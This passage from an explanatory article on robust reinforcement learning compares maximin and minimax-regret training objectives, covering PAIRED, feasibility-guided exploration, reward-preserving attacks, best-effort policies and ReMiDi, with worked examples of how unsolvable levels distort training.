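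Unsolvable levels can do harm even without an exact tie. In an example by Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, while another earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The maximin choice is the first policy, which gives up 100 on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other. Similarly, a small penalty for each movement in the mazes above would make standing still the only maximin policy of the three, because the other two would incur penalties in the sealed maze.

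### Experiments with minimax training

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues compared minimax training with domain randomisation and a new method, PAIRED. PAIRED trains the adversary to raise the agent's regret, which is the best return any policy can earn on a level minus the return the agent earns there. In the sealed maze, every policy has zero regret.

The adversary was a neural network that built each maze one object at a time, placing the agent first, then the goal, then the walls. In minimax training its reward was the negative of the agent's average return, and it did not have to leave a path to the goal. Dennis and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, then ran ten trials per seed on hand-designed mazes that had not appeared in training. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal in two of the hardest tests.

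| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials, but the ten trials of one seed share a policy, so the sample is effectively smaller than 50. The 10% for minimax is five successes, and a single agent that succeeded in half its trials could account for all of them. PAIRED also had a large advantage in a third difficult test, a grid of 16 rooms. Using populations of minimax adversaries and agents did not help much, as these agents learned to solve mazes only about as long as those solved by agents trained with domain randomisation.

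The second experiment used the hopping robot described earlier. Over the first 300 iterations, Dennis and colleagues raised the limit on the adversary's torques from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength. Once the minimax adversary had full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary did not make the task impossible, and the robot trained against it later performed better when mass and friction changed. Pinto and colleagues had shown with RARL that minimax training can produce good hoppers if a cap keeps the adversary weak enough.

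Later comparisons give mixed support for regret over minimax. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) compared a minimax adversary with Robust PLR, which generates random levels, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. In tests on four simulated robots with ten seeds each, the minimax agents had slightly higher returns on all four, but the difference exceeded two standard errors only on the hopper. Both methods performed badly. Beukman and colleagues had deliberately included levels where some regret is unavoidable, which disadvantaged regret-based training.

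The other comparison, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026), includes RARL and PAIRED among its eight baselines on tasks that require a vehicle or robot to stay out of danger. The two strongest baselines were the curriculum methods VDS and PLR. Neither of these later studies repeats the 2020 maze experiment. The case against minimax training on unsolvable levels follows from the objective, not from that experiment, but the evidence that regret works better in practice is less secure.

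### Keeping only feasible levels

The most direct remedy is to remove unsolvable levels from the level set. Sygkounas and colleagues use hand-written checks for this in COvolve, and some of the maze programs their language model writes also check solvability.

A check of this kind is easy to write for a maze, where a program can search for a route to the goal. It is much harder for a hopper under changing forces, because showing that the robot can stay upright may require finding a policy that keeps it upright. A faulty check can harm training by admitting unsolvable levels or by removing difficult ones from which the agent could have learned. Even in a maze, a correct search may find a route that takes longer than the episode allows, which leaves the level unsolvable.

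Instead, So and colleagues learn during training which levels are feasible. In one of their examples, a car is closing in on a slower car ahead, and the level sets how hard the car can brake and how fast it approaches. With a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the car can stop in time. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres, so a crash is unavoidable. If the return is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the icy level gives every policy a worst-case return of −1.

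Therefore, So and colleagues look for the largest subset of levels on which a single policy can always stay safe. Their policy receives the level θ as an input, so if each level in a set has a safe policy, one policy can be safe on all of them by behaving differently on each level. This wouldn't hold for an agent that cannot tell the levels apart. In the earlier two-door game, an agent that knows the level can always pick the good door, but without that knowledge no policy can guarantee picking it on both levels.

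To estimate the feasible set, they train a classifier network to output the probability that a level is feasible. With deterministic dynamics, a single safe episode proves that a level is feasible, but a crash does not prove that it is infeasible, since the current policy may have caused it. They therefore mix two sources of training data. A share α comes from levels already proven feasible, which are always labelled as safe, and the rest comes from the current policy's episodes, labelled by their outcomes.

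Suppose both sources sample a proven level equally often, α is 1/2, and the current policy is safe on that level with probability p. An ideal classifier then outputs (1 + p)/2, which is at least 0.5 even if the policy now always crashes. On an infeasible level it outputs 0, because neither source provides a safe label. A threshold between 0 and 0.5 therefore separates the two cases, although a trained network only approximates the ideal classifier.

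The method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, trains the policy on three kinds of levels:

- levels from the original distribution;
- levels that the classifier currently marks as infeasible, in case a better policy can solve them;
- levels from a buffer of apparently feasible cases on which the policy did badly.

In a hopper task with a gap between two platforms, the classifier first learned that the flat ground was feasible. The search then shifted towards the gap, which eventually received a third of the samples, and the robot learned to recover there.

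So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult levels than the best existing method. Removing the search for new feasible levels cut coverage sharply, and removing the buffer made training unstable. The true feasible set is unknown, so they count a level as feasible if at least one of the compared methods kept the system safe there. Levels where every method failed therefore don't lower any method's score.

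The method's main limitation is that it assumes deterministic dynamics. If chance affects the outcome, one safe episode may be luck, so the classifier no longer has any reliable labels. The resulting policy also has a weaker guarantee than a maximin policy, because it is trained to be safe only on the levels the method found feasible.

### Limiting how much an attack can destroy

Another remedy allows every situation but limits what the adversary may do in it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make it fall whatever it does. Attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take another route if there is one, but if it has to cross, strong attacks there make the task impossible.

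Let Q(s, a) be the best return that an agent can earn after taking action a in state s. Write Q_normal for this value without an attack, Q_worst for its value under the worst permitted attack, and Q_ξ for its value under a particular attack ξ. The attack is α-reward-preserving at s and a if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ].

Every permitted attack qualifies when α = 0, while α = 1 excludes any attack that lowers the best achievable return. For example, suppose that return is normally 0.9 and sealing off the goal would reduce it to 0. Setting α to 0.5 rules out this attack because a return of at least 0.45 must remain achievable.

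The parameter α also sets the price of caution. If attacks lower every value exactly to the permitted bound, the agent compares actions by

(1 − α) Q_worst(s, a) + α Q_normal(s, a).

At α = 0.6, an action that loses 2 under normal conditions is worth taking only if it gains more than 3 in the worst case, but at α = 0.3, a gain of 0.86 is enough.

If the worst permitted attack reduces every action to the same value, Q_worst doesn't distinguish between actions, and the agent ranks them as it would without an attack. It can still learn to recover from disturbances, but it has no reason to prefer a safer route with a lower normal return.

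In a small gridworld, Schott and colleagues gave the adversary broad power over the transitions. Ordinary robust value iteration produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while a version with α = 0.3 reached the goal. For neural networks, their method trains critics to predict the return after attacks of different strengths. In each state, it tests 40 strengths, finds the largest that satisfies the bound, and draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value. The best policy under attack is unknown, so the bound uses a delayed copy of the current policy instead. It therefore preserves a share of the return that this copy could earn, and that return may be much less than the best one.

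The neural experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three seeds and attacks on the robot's observations. Of the values of α that Schott and colleagues tried, 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with it earned more reward, both with and without attacks, than agents trained with a constant or uniformly random attack strength. These results support adapting attack strength to the state. They are weaker evidence about unsolvable levels, because attacks on observations don't change the transitions, and Schott and colleagues left neural experiments with attacks on the dynamics for future work.

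### Choosing among tied policies

If every policy is maximin, one can keep the objective and add a rule for breaking ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties by dominance. One policy strictly dominates another if it earns at least as much on every level and more on at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it, and the paper seeks a policy that is both maximin and best-effort.

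One example has a poor state and a rewarding state. In the poor state, the first action leads to the rewarding state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ. The adversary can choose any ξ from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0 the agent never leaves the poor state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. For any other ξ, the second action is better, so always taking it is the only best-effort policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, always taking the first action earns 2.90, while always taking the second earns 4.50.

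In the table with the sealed maze, this rule eliminates standing still, which both other policies strictly dominate. It doesn't settle the choice between running straight ahead and following the wall, because each does better than the other on one level. So the rule removes dominated policies, but it may leave many others.

Abate and colleagues prove that a maximin best-effort policy always exists for s-rectangular uncertainty sets. One way to find such a policy is to run robust value iteration, keep the tied actions, and run it again on those actions to maximise the best-case return. If only one policy remains, it is best-effort, because any policy that strictly dominated it would have worst-case and best-case returns at least as high and would also have remained. If several policies remain, the algorithm compares how fast their returns change as the transitions move between the worst and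 best cases.

They tested this on slippery grids where each move came in two versions, one with a fixed probability p of slipping and one with an uncertain probability that was at most p, so the uncertain version was never worse. PRISM, a standard tool for analysing MDPs, tended to return whichever version came first in the input. When the fixed version came first, PRISM returned the uncertain version in only 21% of states on a grid with 10,000 states. The second run raised this to 100% and increased the computing time from 48.9 to 54.4 seconds. On smaller grids, the two runs together took nearly twice as long as a single run.

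The method does not need exact transition probabilities, but it needs an explicit description of the uncertainty set, which must be s-rectangular. Physics simulators rarely meet these conditions. The method also breaks only exact ties. In the example with returns of 100 and −1, the policy that earns 0 on both levels is the only maximin policy of the two, so there is no tie to break. Abate and colleagues suggest also considering policies that are nearly maximin, which would help in such cases.

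### Regret and the PAIRED algorithm

Replacing return with regret changes what the adversary looks for. The regret of a policy on a level is

max over π′ of U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π),

and a minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over the level set is as small as possible. If the three policies in the table with the sealed maze are the only ones available, their regrets are:

| Policy | Open room | Winding maze | Sealed maze | Largest regret |
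|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run straight ahead | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | **0.4** |
| Follow the left-hand wall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stand still | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

The sealed maze no longer affects the choice. Levels that the agent has mastered also have zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret looks for solvable levels that the agent can't yet solve well.

Computing regret requires the best possible return on each level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED uses a second agent, the antagonist, as a substitute. The agent that the designer wants to train is the protagonist. Each round has four steps:

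1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes on it.
3. PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update their networks to raise this estimate, and the protagonist updates its network to lower it.

Taking the antagonist's best episode exaggerates the regret on levels where luck matters. Suppose each agent runs four episodes, with a 50% chance of reaching the goal in each, and success is worth 1. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though the agents are equally good. On a sealed maze, the estimated regret is still zero.

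PAIRED tends to produce easy levels first because rewards are higher for quicker routes. With a limit of 250 steps, reaching the goal on step 20 earns 0.93 and reaching it on step 100 earns 0.64. If the protagonist fails in both cases, the adversary gains more from a level the antagonist solves in 20 steps than from one it solves in 100. Once the protagonist learns to solve the easier level, the adversary has to find a harder one.

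Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy if the three learners are in equilibrium and the antagonist and the level are jointly a best response to the protagonist, meaning that no simultaneous change of level and antagonist would raise the regret. Equilibrium alone does not guarantee this. Suppose both agents stand still and the adversary picks the sealed maze. No learner can improve its result by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, but the protagonist has learned nothing. If the adversary switched to the open room and the antagonist started to run, the regret would rise to 0.9.

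In practice, the three learners may not reach any equilibrium. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, point out that a maze adversary must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward and often settles on a narrow set of designs. In a car-racing simulator, the antagonist pulled ahead on early tracks and the protagonist never caught up. The tracks then became simpler, because the antagonist could do well on easy tracks where the protagonist failed. After five million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily.

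Mediratta and colleagues tried rewarding the networks for varied behaviour, replacing the learned adversary with random edits to existing levels, and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. They report that such changes let PAIRED match or exceed the leading methods of the time. PAIRED still has to train a second agent solely to estimate regret.

### When minimax regret ensures success

The strongest argument for regret is a theorem by Dennis and colleagues about tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. It has three conditions:

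- Every return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is better than every failure.
- The gap S_min − F_max is larger than the spread of returns within either group.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, every minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

To see why, let C be the gap S_min − F_max. The policy in the third condition has a regret below C on every level, because it and the best policy both succeed on solvable levels and both fail on unsolvable ones. A policy that fails on a solvable level earns at most F_max where at least S_min was possible, so its regret is at least C and it cannot be a minimax regret policy. In the example with returns of 100 and −1, minimax regret selects the policy that earns 100, because its largest regret is 1.

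The theorem doesn't cover Dennis and colleagues' own maze rewards. Failure earns 0, while success earns between 0.1, for reaching the goal on the last step, and nearly 1. The gap between failure and the lowest success is 0.1, which is smaller than the spread of about 0.9 among successes, so the second condition fails. The conclusion can fail too. Suppose there are only two policies. The first earns 0.7 on an easy level and 0.15 on a hard one, and the second earns 0.9 and 0. Their largest regrets are 0.2 and 0.15, so minimax regret selects the second policy, which fails on the hard level. A designer could restore the second condition by adding a large bonus for reaching the goal.

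### Regret that no policy can remove

The third condition fails when the agent can't tell which level it is on and the levels require different behaviour. Beukman and colleagues show that regret can then produce the same kind of tie as an unsolvable level. Their example combines ordinary mazes with two T-shaped ones, where the goal is at the left or right end and the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going to the wrong end earns −1.

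Tossing a coin earns 0 on average in both T-mazes, where an agent that knew the level would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1 on each, and no policy can get it below 1 on both. In the ordinary mazes, success earns 0.9 and failure 0, so regret there is at most 0.9. Every policy that tosses a fair coin in the T-mazes thus has a largest regret of 1 and is a minimax regret policy, even if it stands still in all the ordinary mazes. An adversary that maximises regret presents only the T-mazes, and the agent stops learning although it could still improve elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

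Their refinement solves a series of games:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses at equilibrium.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history that could occur on those levels, and remove the levels from the set.
3. Minimise the largest regret on the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

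In the example, the first game fixes the agent's behaviour in the T-mazes as a coin toss and removes those mazes, and the next game trains the agent on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy is still minimax regret over the whole set, and that no step raises the largest regret on the levels not yet used. However, the fixed behaviour can hurt performance in ordinary mazes. If one looks like a T-maze at first, the agent has to behave as it would in the T-maze until its observations differ.

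The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this procedure with several buffers of levels. One test was a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. A correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. On others the answer is hidden, and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level earns −9.7 on average when 10 is possible, a regret of 19.7, while the regret on a visible level is at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi did as well as Robust PLR on the hidden levels and chose correctly on the visible ones.

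The robot experiments had a similar design. On some levels the robot had to walk forward while the adversary altered its actions, and on others it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. Beukman and colleagues then measured how well the robots walked without disturbances. The table shows mean returns and standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
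|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR (regret) | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Minimax | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | **257 ± 35** | **321 ± 16** | **193 ± 2** | **344 ± 21** |

ReMiDi's advantage is large on all four robots, but these tasks were designed to show the problem it solves. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy could do well on every level or because regret estimates were imprecise. ReMiDi also requires a way to determine whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their experiments, but doing so may be impractical in larger environments.

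### When maximin is still the right aim

If the best achievable return is the same number c on every level, the regret of a policy is c − U_θ(π), and maximin and minimax regret select the same policies. In the two-door game, for example, an agent that knows the level earns 4.74 on either one, so the maximin policy, which guarantees 4.29, also has the smallest possible worst-case regret, 0.45.

When the best returns differ between levels, the choice depends on whether the designer needs a guaranteed minimum. In the open room and the winding maze, minimax regret selects running straight ahead, which earns only 0.1 in the winding maze. Maximin selects following the wall, which earns at least 0.4 on both levels. If a robot has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out, a low return may mean it is stranded, and doing nearly as well as possible in average-sized rooms does not make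 up for that. Maximin is then the better objective, provided that every level is solvable and could plausibly occur.

Maximin's ranking of two policies also does not depend on any other policy, whereas their ranking by regret can change when a new policy raises the best achievable return. Suppose a new policy earns 0.2 in the open room and 0.8 in the winding maze. The largest regret of running straight ahead then rises from 0.4 to 0.7, while that of following the wall stays at 0.5, so following the wall now ranks higher.

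A tie caused by an unsolvable level can still be informative. If the designer must account for an icy road on which every policy crashes, the maximin value shows that no policy can guarantee safety. The remedy may then be a lower speed limit or better brakes.
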